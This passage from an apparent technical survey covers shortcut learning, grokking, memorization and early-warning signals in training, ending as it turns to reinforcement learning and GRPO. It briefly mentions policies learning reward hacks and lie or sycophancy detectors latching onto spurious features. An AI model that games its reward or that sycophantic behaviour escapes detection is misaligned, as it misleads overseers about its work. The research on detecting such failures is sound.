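| Network | CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits |
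|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

In the portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's gender. Recognising gender takes more processing than recognising a watermark, which probably explains why the early blocks contributed so little.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also built the opposite hybrids, with early blocks from the skewed network and later blocks trained on clean pictures. The errors that remain in these hybrids measure how much of the core feature the skewed blocks have lost. They call this loss "forgetting", which is unrelated to forgetting events. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer of the ResNet-18 on clean pictures would remove about two thirds of the damage. The early and middle blocks had mostly kept the information about the birds,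 but the last layer was not using it.

No single block accounted for a whole shortcut in any dataset or network. This doesn't directly contradict Murali and colleagues, because prediction depth shows where an answer first becomes readable, while the hybrids show which layers have to change for the errors to disappear. A watermark may be readable very early even if many later layers also adapt to it. But the results do count against a general rule that early layers reveal shortcuts. If a network used gender to predict hair colour, its prediction depth plot would probably have no early peak and might look like that of a network doing the intended task. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not compute prediction depth, so their results don't test this directly. Their main experiments also used networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose early layers may have had little left to learn.

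### Difficulty scores that follow the background

Fazla and Hashemi measured difficulty with EL2N, the size of the network's error early in training. The score for the same bird changed when they removed the Waterbirds backgrounds. With the backgrounds in place, minority pictures consistently scored higher than majority ones, as one would expect from the log 2 theorem.

They also trained networks on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone, and compared the average losses with those of a network they had deliberately made to rely on the shortcut. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of losses are proportional, was 0.823 for the backgrounds and 0.568 for the birds. The 0.568 is weaker evidence of a relationship than it looks, because losses are never negative and even unrelated losses have a cosine similarity well above zero. The comparison shows only that average losses *can*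 follow the background, since the shortcut-reliant network was biased by design.

Another of their experiments gives more practical evidence. They computed EL2N after a tenth of the usual training, kept 10% of the pictures and trained a new network on those. These are its accuracies on the worst group:

| Dataset | Lowest EL2N | Random choice | Highest EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.9% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
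| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 1.8% | 52.7% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 53.5% | 66.0% | 35.2% |
| City and country cars | 35.6% | 51.1% | 28.5% |

Choosing the easiest pictures was worse than choosing at random on all four datasets, as we would expect if those are the pictures the shortcut classifies correctly. Choosing the hardest helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two. For cats and dogs, a tenth of the data is 180 pictures, fewer than the 300 in the minority, so the selection may have consisted largely of minority pictures and reversed the shortcut. When Fazla and Hashemi kept 20% instead, accuracy on the worst group rose to 77.6%. A low score is a fairly reliable sign that the shortcut works on a picture, but it is hard to know how to use a high score.

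Fazla and Hashemi give each picture two scores, one for the background and one for the bird. They first train a network briefly, giving extra weight to the pictures with the lowest losses, so that it learns the easiest feature. They then train a second network with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it gains little from learning the same feature again. A picture's average loss in the first network is its background score, and its average loss in the second is its bird score. The bird score was about the same for majority and minority pictures. A network trained on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.2% for one trained on the whole dataset.

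This method comes close to the feature-level measurement that a signature would need, and it uses no background labels. But it only separates an easy feature from a harder one, and the researchers themselves decide that the easy one is spurious. On a dataset without a shortcut, the first network would learn whichever feature of the birds was easiest.

### Finding the minority from its early losses

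Several methods also try to repair the network by finding the minority examples and giving them more weight. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks at the same time, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network's loss multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and q is a constant. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one at p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so training reinforces what the network has already begun to learn.

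In training the other network, each example's weight is the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. A gull in a forest might have a loss of 2.0 in the biased network and 0.5 in the other, for a weight of 0.8. A gull over the sea, with losses of 0.1 and 0.5, would have a weight of 0.17. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of training "be different" supervision because it pushes the other network away from the biased one.

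*Just Train Twice* is simpler. It trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, lists the training examples that the network gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. The XOR results showed that training of the first network can stop too early for its errors to identify the minority examples. If training stops too late, the network has memorized the minority examples and the list is almost empty.

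Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, tried to make the timing less arbitrary. They proved that a two-layer network relies more on a spurious feature than on the intended one at the start of training under the same condition as in the log 2 theorem, if a feature's strength is measured by its squared size. For example, if 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background, the background's squared size has to be more than about 1.1 times the bird's.

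They also proved that slightly later in training, once the network has fitted the simplest patterns, each feature's influence depends on its noise relative to its size. If this ratio is ten times smaller for the background than for the bird, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to the output on majority examples (an output of 1 would be a complete fit).

Their method, SPARE, therefore looks at the network's outputs after the first few epochs. Within each class, it sorts the examples into clusters with similar outputs, and then it samples examples from small clusters more often during the rest of training. Yang and colleagues compared the methods by accuracy on the worst group:

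| Dataset | Ordinary training | *Learning from Failure* | *Just Train Twice* | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 78.0% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Celebrity portraits | 47.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| City and country cars | 28.4% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

The pictures of cars contain two shortcuts, since both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. *Just Train Twice* corrected a different shortcut when its first network trained for one extra epoch. When that network stopped after one epoch, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on cars with a mismatched background and by 13.3 on cars with a mismatched object. When it stopped after two, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3. With SPARE, they were 5.3 and 3.1, respectively.

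These figures measure the performance of the repaired networks, not how well the methods find minority examples. To test the latter, Yang and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs sorted into nine broad classes, with no deliberately planted shortcut. They inspected SPARE's clusters at a few early epochs, focusing on those the network often confused with another class. The network had classified many frogs as insects. The pictures showed that it associated green leaves with insects, and Grad-CAM confirmed that it still did at the end of training.

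Yang and colleagues then labeled the backgrounds of the frogs and insects by hand. SPARE had put 92.8% of the minority pictures in the minority group, compared with 82.6% for *Just Train Twice*. The comparison favors SPARE somewhat, because it concerns a shortcut that SPARE had found. It also measures only recall, which ignores majority pictures that a method wrongly puts in the minority group. Even so, this is one of the better examples of someone using training dynamics to find a shortcut they hadn't known about.

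All of the methods rely on human knowledge. *Just Train Twice* and *Learning from Failure* need a validation set with group labels to choose settings such as the stopping time. These labels mark, for example, whether each picture shows a waterbird on land. Yang and colleagues also used group labels to choose SPARE's epoch on the standard datasets, though they considered only the first one or two epochs. On Restricted ImageNet, they inspected the clusters instead.

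Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, observe that methods which infer the groups still need validation labels to specify which biases to correct. Their own method needs no group labels. It searches a trained network's internal representation for features shared by examples of different classes that the network puts in the same class. They recommend using labeled pictures from outside the training set, because the network may have memorized the training pictures and so make no revealing mistakes on them.

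A cluster of difficult examples can also arise without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network's bias toward simple examples can harm one group just because that group is more complex for the model, even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut. Early outputs could separate such groups too, and giving the harder one more weight might be reasonable, but reporting a shortcut would be wrong.

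### Why the majority looks learned and the minority looks memorized

Baldock and colleagues measured each picture's prediction depth twice, once in networks trained on it and once in networks that had never seen it. Typical pictures had a low depth both times, while rare or unclear ones often had a high depth both times. A third group, which most networks misclassified in the same way, had a low depth when left out of training and a high depth when included, because these pictures had little in common with others that shared their label. This group included mislabeled pictures and correctly labeled pictures of birds flying against a blue sky, which the networks misclassified as airplanes.

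In tests of second-split forgetting, Maini and colleagues saw a network forget pictures with unusual backgrounds early, including horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The labels were correct, but the network had apparently learned to associate blue with airplanes and green with horses.

Together with the earlier results on loss and consistency, this suggests the following pattern for a network that relies on a shortcut, with ordinary cases for comparison:

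| Example | Early loss | Depth if left out | Depth if trained on | Second-split forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, solved by a general rule | Low | Low, right answer | Low | Late or never |
| Majority, solved by the shortcut | Low | Low, right answer | Low | Late or never |
| Minority | High | Low, wrong answer | High | Early |
| Mislabeled | High | Low, wrong answer | High | Early |
| Rare and unlike the rest | High | High, varied answers | High | Late |

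The entries are tendencies, and real examples will often fall in between. The first two rows have the same entries, as do the third and fourth. The measurements can identify examples that a network probably had to memorize, and can often separate contradicted examples from rare ones. They do not separate a shortcut from a general rule on majority examples, or a shortcut's exceptions from wrong labels on minority examples.

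Depth can break the first tie only when the shortcut is much easier than the intended task should be. Breaking the second requires looking at the images. Mislabeled trucks have little in common except their wrong labels, whereas the insect images that SPARE put in its small cluster all lacked green leaves. A group of contradicted examples that share a visible trait is better evidence of a shortcut than any single high score.

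### What an alarm would still require

To interpret an early peak or a separate cluster, a developer would first need to know what a normal run looks like for that task and architecture. Murali and colleagues could compare KMNIST with and without the patch, but someone with a new dataset has no shortcut-free version for comparison. Records of many runs on tasks of known difficulty would help, particularly runs without any shortcut, since only those can show how often a peak is a false alarm.

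They would also need to know what the classifier is for, since one used with a camera that photographs only one hedge might safely use green leaves to recognise insects.

The final check would be to test the network on pictures in which the suspected feature and the intended one point to different labels. A small set can be enough. Suppose the Waterbirds developer collects 20 new pictures of gulls in forests. A network with 97% accuracy on such pictures would get about one wrong on average, while one with 60% accuracy would get about eight wrong. Measurements from the first epoch or two of training can help the developer choose which pictures to collect.

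In Dominoes, the two halves agree in every training picture, so there is no minority of examples whose losses or clusters could hint at the shortcut. The developer's only clue would be the low depth, and they would have to think of separating the halves.

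## Transformers and language models: delayed generalization, shortcut cues and memorized text

Image classifiers usually learn patterns that many images share before they memorize the exceptions. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, sometimes memorize the whole training set first and learn the general rule much later.

### Memorizing first

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and drops multiples of 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from the equations alone how the numbers relate.

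A model trained on half of the equations reached almost perfect accuracy on them within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking.

The delay depends on the amount of data. When the training set contained 25–30% of the equations in a table of permutations, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize in the time available, even with 95% of the table. Near-perfect training accuracy is therefore not always followed by generalization.

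Most of the measurements used on image classifiers would not detect the change. While the network gets every training equation right, there are no forgetting events, and the training loss is already close to zero. The memorization score does change, depending on when training stops. At step 10,000, an equation that the network can solve only if it was in the training set has a score near 1. By step 1,000,000, the network would solve it even without training on it, so the score is near 0, although the network trained on that equation has answered it correctly throughout.

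### What happens on the plateau

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that such a network learns. They trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

The algorithm resembles a clock with 113 hours, on which 20 hours after 100 o'clock is 7 o'clock. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for a whole-number frequency k. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b into w(a + b), then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

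With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network added up five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which left only one answer with a high score.

Nanda and colleagues used these five key frequencies to define two measures of progress. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss after they delete everything from its output except a constant and the key frequencies, so it shows how well the clock algorithm works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after they delete only the key frequencies. A memorized solution should be spread over all frequencies and hardly suffer from this, so a rising excluded loss means that the network is coming to depend on the algorithm. The run had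 three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs. Training loss and excluded loss both fell.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorized solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

So the general rule grew for about 8,000 epochs before it had a noticeable effect on the test loss. But both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that they could not have predicted when the test loss would drop, even with these measures.

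### Why the general rule wins

The third phase happened because Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Varma, Shah and colleagues based a theory on this effect in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that produces answers, and it is more efficient if it can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters. More confidence in correct answers lowers the training loss even when accuracy is already perfect, while weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters.

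Suppose memorizing needs parameters of total size 10 to reach a certain confidence and the general rule needs 6. The penalties are then in the ratio 100 to 36, so training can keep lowering the total loss by shifting from the memorizing circuit to the general one. If the rule is also slower to learn, the network memorizes first and switches later. In a simulation with two circuits, Varma and colleagues found that the test loss never fell when the rule was less efficient, and that it fell without delay when both circuits were equally fast to learn.

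Each new training example makes memorization less efficient but doesn't affect the efficiency of a general rule. The theory therefore predicts a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this by further training networks that had already generalized, using only a small part of the same data. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 networks close to the critical size, and at least six generalized only partly, one with 83% test accuracy. The theory had predicted or at least suggested these new effects, which is unusually good evidence for a theory of training.

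The theory is incomplete, since networks can grok without weight decay, as they did in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. They point out that realistic tasks involve many circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency, so a sudden switch may be specific to tasks like modular arithmetic.

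They did not study shortcuts, but the theory suggests that weight decay should dislodge one only if there are enough minority examples, however large the rest of the dataset is. The shortcut and the intended rule both handle all the majority examples, so adding more of these makes neither less efficient. Only the minority examples make the shortcut less efficient, because a network that relies on it has to memorize them. Without any minority examples, weight decay would favour whichever rule is more efficient.

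The inputs can also delay generalization. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced grokking on algorithmic datasets by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information. They also found grokking in linear regression, so late generalization is not evidence of any particular mechanism in a transformer.

### Warnings that do not require the answer

The size of the parameters is the simplest candidate for a signal that can be measured without knowing the solution. In Nanda and colleagues' network, it declined smoothly during the second phase. But according to *ILDR* (2026), which looks for early signs of grokking in a network's internal representations, this decline typically comes during or after the jump in test accuracy.

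Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found even less warning in a task where the network has to decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Parameter size stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, although the plateau lasted for thousands of epochs. The long warning in modular addition may therefore be specific to that task.

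Lin and Wang got an earlier signal by copying the network at many points on the plateau, briefly changing each copy's weight decay, and recording when the copy generalized. In one run, the changes had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. After that, a stronger pulse of weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner and a weaker one made it generalize later, although test accuracy was still at chance. This shows that something inside the network had already settled. The method is no use as an early warning, because mapping that single run took 3,310 additional training runs, each continued until the copy generalized.

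In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) proposed a signal that can be computed from only the current network and some training data. One copy of the network is trained on batch A and then batch B, and another on B and then A. The *commutator defect* is the distance between the two copies divided by the product of the lengths of the first steps on A and B. If the loss surface is so flat that the gradients do not change as the parameters move, the order makes no difference and the defect is 0.

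Consider a network with one parameter θ, a loss of θ²/2 on batch A and (θ − 1)²/2 on batch B, and a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from θ = 2, a step on A moves θ to 1.8, and a step on B then moves it to 1.72. In the reverse order, θ moves to 1.9 and then to 1.71. The final values differ by 0.01. Dividing this by the product of the first steps' lengths, 0.2 and 0.1, gives a defect of 0.01/0.02 = 0.5.

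Xu raised an alarm when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level. On SCAN, where the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs generalized late. The alarm came before generalization in 11 of them and never came in the other. The time between the alarm and generalization was 44% to 97% of the time the network took to generalize. Adding noise that raised the defect made the network generalize about a third sooner on SCAN but had no effect on modular arithmetic.

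However, an early alarm did not mean early generalization. In a task of counting open brackets, three runs with the same learning rate set off the alarm at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500. They generalized in the opposite order, at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively. Runs on modular arithmetic that never generalized also showed 30- to 50-fold growth in curvature, exceeding the tenfold part of the threshold.

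These are the warnings side by side:

| Signal and task | Must the solution be known? | Warning before generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss, modular addition | Yes | About 8,000 epochs |
| Restricted loss, odd or even | Yes | About 50 epochs |
| Parameter size, odd or even | No | None |
| Response to weight decay, odd or even | No, but it needs test data and thousands of runs | About 4,000 epochs |
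| Commutator defect, SCAN | No | 44–97% of the time to generalization |

A signal that appears long before generalization is of little use if it also appears in runs that never generalize. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with 466 grokking runs. Parameter size gave useful warnings on ordinary runs, but none once Howe changed the training so that parameter size no longer determined when the network generalized. A label-free signal based on the spectrum of the network's representations at first gave 34,200 steps of warning. But in a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance, it also gave warnings in new runs that never generalized. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the changes to the training method.

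It is unclear how much of this applies to larger models. Grokking is not confined to arithmetic tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. However, *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a transformer that reached about 98% on familiar additions and subtractions but stayed at 0% on a held-out pair of numbers despite prolonged training.

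### Maps of a text dataset

Language models usually start with pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word or a missing one in a huge collection of text. Developers can then fine-tune them on a smaller set of labeled examples. In many experiments, the model has to classify the first sentence in a pair as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither.

Such data contain several shortcuts. People who write contradictions tend to use words such as "nobody" and "never", so negation predicts the label "contradiction". Sentences that share most of their words often follow from each other, but "the dog chased the cat" does not imply "the cat chased the dog".

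*Dataset Cartography* places each training example on a map with two coordinates. Its confidence is the average probability that the model gives the correct label over the E epochs of training, μ = (1/E) Σ p_e. Its variability is the standard deviation of that probability, σ = √((1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²). Here are four invented examples:

| Probability of the correct label in epochs 1–4 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
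|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.34 | Ambiguous |

The model learns the third example, forgets it and learns it again, but learns the last one steadily. Both examples fall in the same region because neither coordinate depends on the order of the epochs.

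The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on different thirds of several datasets. They then tested it on data that other people had collected separately, or had designed to be difficult. The tasks were finding the word a sentence refers to (WinoGrande), sentence pairs (SNLI) and matching questions to answers (QNLI):

| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
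| Everything | 86.0% | 61.8% | 81.7% |
| A random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 78.3% |
| The hardest third | 87.2% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| The most ambiguous third | 87.6% | 63.5% | 83.9% |

On WinoGrande, training on the third of examples with the highest confidence gave only 83.9% accuracy. This result would be expected if the model solves many easy examples by a shortcut, and it resembles the results for image classifiers trained only on easy pictures. But the easy examples may also have given a low score because they are repetitive. The experiments included no planted shortcut and no check of which cues the model used, so they are at best indirect evidence that models learn cues like negation early.

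Easy examples are also necessary. The model failed to learn anything when trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough to make training work again.

They deliberately flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande examples. In a test with equal numbers of flipped and unflipped examples, confidence alone separated the two perfectly, though flipping only examples that were originally easy made the test easier. They then applied the same detector to the original data. Of the examples it flagged, 67% were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it did not flag.

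If a model relied on negation, the map would presumably mix the examples this shortcut gets right with the easy examples, and its exceptions with the mislabeled ones, as the image measurements do.

### Fitting, settling and memorizing

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in news articles, after shuffling up to half of the labels. BERT first fitted the general patterns, and its accuracy rose quickly. Hardly anything changed for the next several epochs. BERT then memorized the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new text fell.

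During the settling phase, BERT gave the mislabeled words their shuffled labels less often than random guessing would have, because it was still giving them the right ones. If training stopped in this phase, shuffling 30% of the labels lowered its performance on new text by only 0.9%. Grouping the examples by their loss was enough to detect the wrong labels, with an F1 score above 90% in every experiment (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are really mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that get flagged).

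Networks fine-tuned on text therefore also learn general patterns before wrong labels, and the two stages are further apart. When Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10, it began memorizing wrong labels immediately. Pretraining on text seems to cause the pause between the stages, since BERT had no such pause when it started from random parameters.

Forgetting events are a less useful measure for pretrained language models. On the news articles, BERT later forgot 3% of the examples it had learned, compared with 10% for the same network without pretraining and 78% for an older type of language network. Toneva and colleagues had found that rates were similar across different image networks. Because forgetting is so rare in a pretrained model, most examples have a count of zero, and the count cannot be used to rank them.

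The link between rarity and late learning also fails in one case. Tänzer and colleagues removed nearly all sentences containing place names, leaving between 5 and 95. BERT fitted the remaining sentences, and tended to learn them earlier when there were fewer of them. But it could not recognize new place names with fewer than 25 examples, and it needed about 100 to do so reasonably well. Fast learning of these sentences was therefore not a sign that BERT had learned a general rule.

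This experiment also suggests that a fine-tuned model relying on a shortcut, such as negation, might ignore a handful of counterexamples during the settling phase, just as it ignores wrong labels. Tänzer and colleagues planted no shortcut, so this remains to be tested.

A model that stops giving an answer may still have learned the rule behind it. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 21 multiple-choice tasks and then trained it further on random answers to the same questions. On some tasks, such as scientific questions, it learned the random answers but still answered new questions correctly. On others, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, its answers to new questions also became nearly random.

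Examples the model learned first tended to be the last it forgot, but the link was weak. The model's confidence about an example beforehand did not predict whether it would forget that example. Even after the model had apparently lost a skill, a simple classifier trained on its internal representations could still recover the right answers.

### Which of two features a language model picks

The log 2 theorem takes the strength of each feature as given. Researchers have tried to measure that strength by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to tell apart two sets of texts that differ in two ways. In one case, the first set had Spanish texts with computer code and the second had English texts without code. The model was then shown English texts with code and Spanish texts without code, and it classified them by language.

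After repeating this with 37 features in hundreds of combinations, the researchers gave each feature a single rating, like a chess rating. The difference between two ratings predicts which feature the model will use and how decisively. Ratings calculated without the pair being tested still predicted the feature used in 92.4% of pairs. Lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn another difference between its two sets of examples.

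The ratings depend on more than the features themselves. When the researchers trained classifiers on the model's internal activity, without changing the model itself, the features ranked noticeably differently. Reversing the correlation between two features also sometimes changed which one the model learned. The model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed.

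In these datasets the two features always agree, so nothing in the texts and labels shows which one is intended. The researchers found that naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuning towards it. This is consistent with the argument about two worlds with the same training data, because the prompt is part of the data and differs between the worlds.

The ratings come from tests on new texts after training, so they do not show whether the winning feature was learned sooner. They could still help a developer decide which shortcuts to test for first.

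### When each passage appears only once

In pretraining, a model typically trains on most passages only once or a few times. The loss on a passage's first appearance measures how well the model predicts new text from the same source. Memorization cannot lower this loss unless the passage duplicates earlier text, but a shortcut can, because it also works on new text from that source. An ordinary pretraining curve therefore largely separates generalization from memorization, but it does not separate an intended rule from a shortcut.

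To tell whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers need a definition that requires more than correct predictions. In a 2022 study of memorization during the training of very large language models, Tirumala and colleagues counted a piece of text as memorized if the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) was correct. Wei and colleagues criticize this definition because it is simply accuracy. A model that completes "two plus two equals" with "four" would count as having memorized the sentence, even if it had never read it.

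*Counterfactual memorization* avoids this by extending the memorization score to text. It replaces the chance of a correct label with a measure such as the share of a passage's tokens that a model predicts correctly. This again requires many training runs, which hardly anyone could afford for a current language model.

Like its counterpart for pictures, the score also misses memorized text that has many copies in the training data. If a licence text appears in ten thousand documents, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so that document scores near zero even if the model can reproduce the licence word for word. Another definition that Wei and colleagues describe deals with this by counting copies. A string is *k-eidetic memorized* if the model can be made to produce it and at most k training examples contain it. A telephone number from one document is then a clear case of memorization,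 while a well-known postal code that appears in thousands is closer to common knowledge. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, states that there is no clear boundary between memorization and generalization and uses an intuitive one.

A language model may memorize individual strings early in training, while it is still learning general patterns. Tänzer and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which older language networks memorized single, unusual examples in the first phase of training.

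The signals from image classification do not transfer easily to a single pass:

- **Forgetting events.** Toneva and colleagues checked each picture whenever it came up in a training batch. If a passage comes up once, there is one check and there can be no forgetting event. Researchers can test saved checkpoints instead, but a correct answer from before the passage appeared is not something the model learned from it. The time available for forgetting also differs. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps in a run of 100,000, a passage from step 5,000 has ten later checkpoints and one from step 95,000 has only one.
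- **Variance of gradients.** Text has no pixels. One could use the lists of numbers with which the model represents each token, but these change during training, and so does the scale of the gradients. A passage also has a separate prediction for every token instead of one class. Finally, the checkpoints before the passage appeared would record only how the model changed in general.
- **Loss trajectories.** These are still well defined if someone evaluates the same passages at every checkpoint. The most informative part would be the drop when the model reads the passage and how much of it remains later, compared with similar passages it has not read.
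- **Consistency scores.** The definition needs no change, but computing them requires retraining the model many times.

Garg and colleagues found memorized pictures by measuring the loss curvature around each input and averaging it over the epochs, so their method has similar problems. Xu's commutator defect concerns the parameters and needs only two batches, so one could compute it during a single pass. But it describes the whole model and does not identify which passages the model has memorized.

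*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) tracks memorization and generalization across checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model. The researchers measured memorization by the model's loss on passages from the pretraining data, and generalization by its performance on standard tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. They used 10,000 passages and 10,000 test questions in each area. They avoided the usual test loss because a program can be correct without matching the reference solution token by token.

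The analysis focuses on examples that the model gets right at some point and keeps getting right until the end. This makes the moment of learning well defined but leaves out examples that the model learned and then forgot. The test questions are also a different kind of text from the pretraining passages, so a delay between the two curves could mean that the questions are harder.

### Forecasting a known mechanism

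Researchers can do better when they already understand the mechanism. Howe studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head responds to the next "Harry" by predicting "Potter". The induction head depends on a simpler component in an earlier layer, which attends to the previous token.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with many repetitions. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared abruptly between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler component passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the networks passed it almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well but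 gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already happening.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could never acquire the ability, either because their language had no repetitions or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Such runs are rarely available for real models because most published model series contain a single run for each configuration.

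The order of events was the same in those published series. In five versions of the Pythia models, the simpler component was already present after about 1.07 billion tokens, and the induction ability appeared at about 2.1 billion. Two generations of OLMo models followed the same order. The smallest Pythia model later lost part of its induction ability, so a model can also forget a general mechanism during pretraining, and checkpoints can reveal the loss.

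The length of the warning depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The length was much more stable as a share of the time to the event, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way through.

Howe then designed a language to defeat the method. In this language, attending to the previous token was useful in itself, so the simpler component developed even in networks that could never learn to continue a sequence. The alarm went off in all ten such networks. Howe then required a second sign at the same checkpoint, a slight improvement in continuing repeated sequences. The combined alarm had no false positives in either language and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the new one. To choose the second sign, Howe had to know which ability the component was supposed to lead to.

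## What the four signals become in reinforcement learning

Howe's transformers, like the image classifiers, learned from fixed datasets, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data. The Waterbirds backgrounds were in the training images from the first step, whereas a policy can't learn a hack until one of its own rollouts contains it. Once training has made the hack more common, later batches contain more examples of it. There is also no fixed label to memorize or forget, since one prompt may produce an honest solution, a hack and a dozen failures in the same batch.

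The loss no longer measures success either. The simplest policy loss multiplies the log-probability of each action by the reward of the attempt it belongs to, averages these products over the batch and reverses the sign. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a programming tutorial, explains that the gradient of this loss is useful only for the parameters that generated the data. If a developer keeps lowering the loss on one batch, the policy usually gets worse, so OpenAI advises watching the average reward and ignoring the loss.

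### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, compares rollouts of the same prompt with each other:

1. The policy writes G rollouts for one prompt.
2. A checker, such as a set of tests, gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
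4. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

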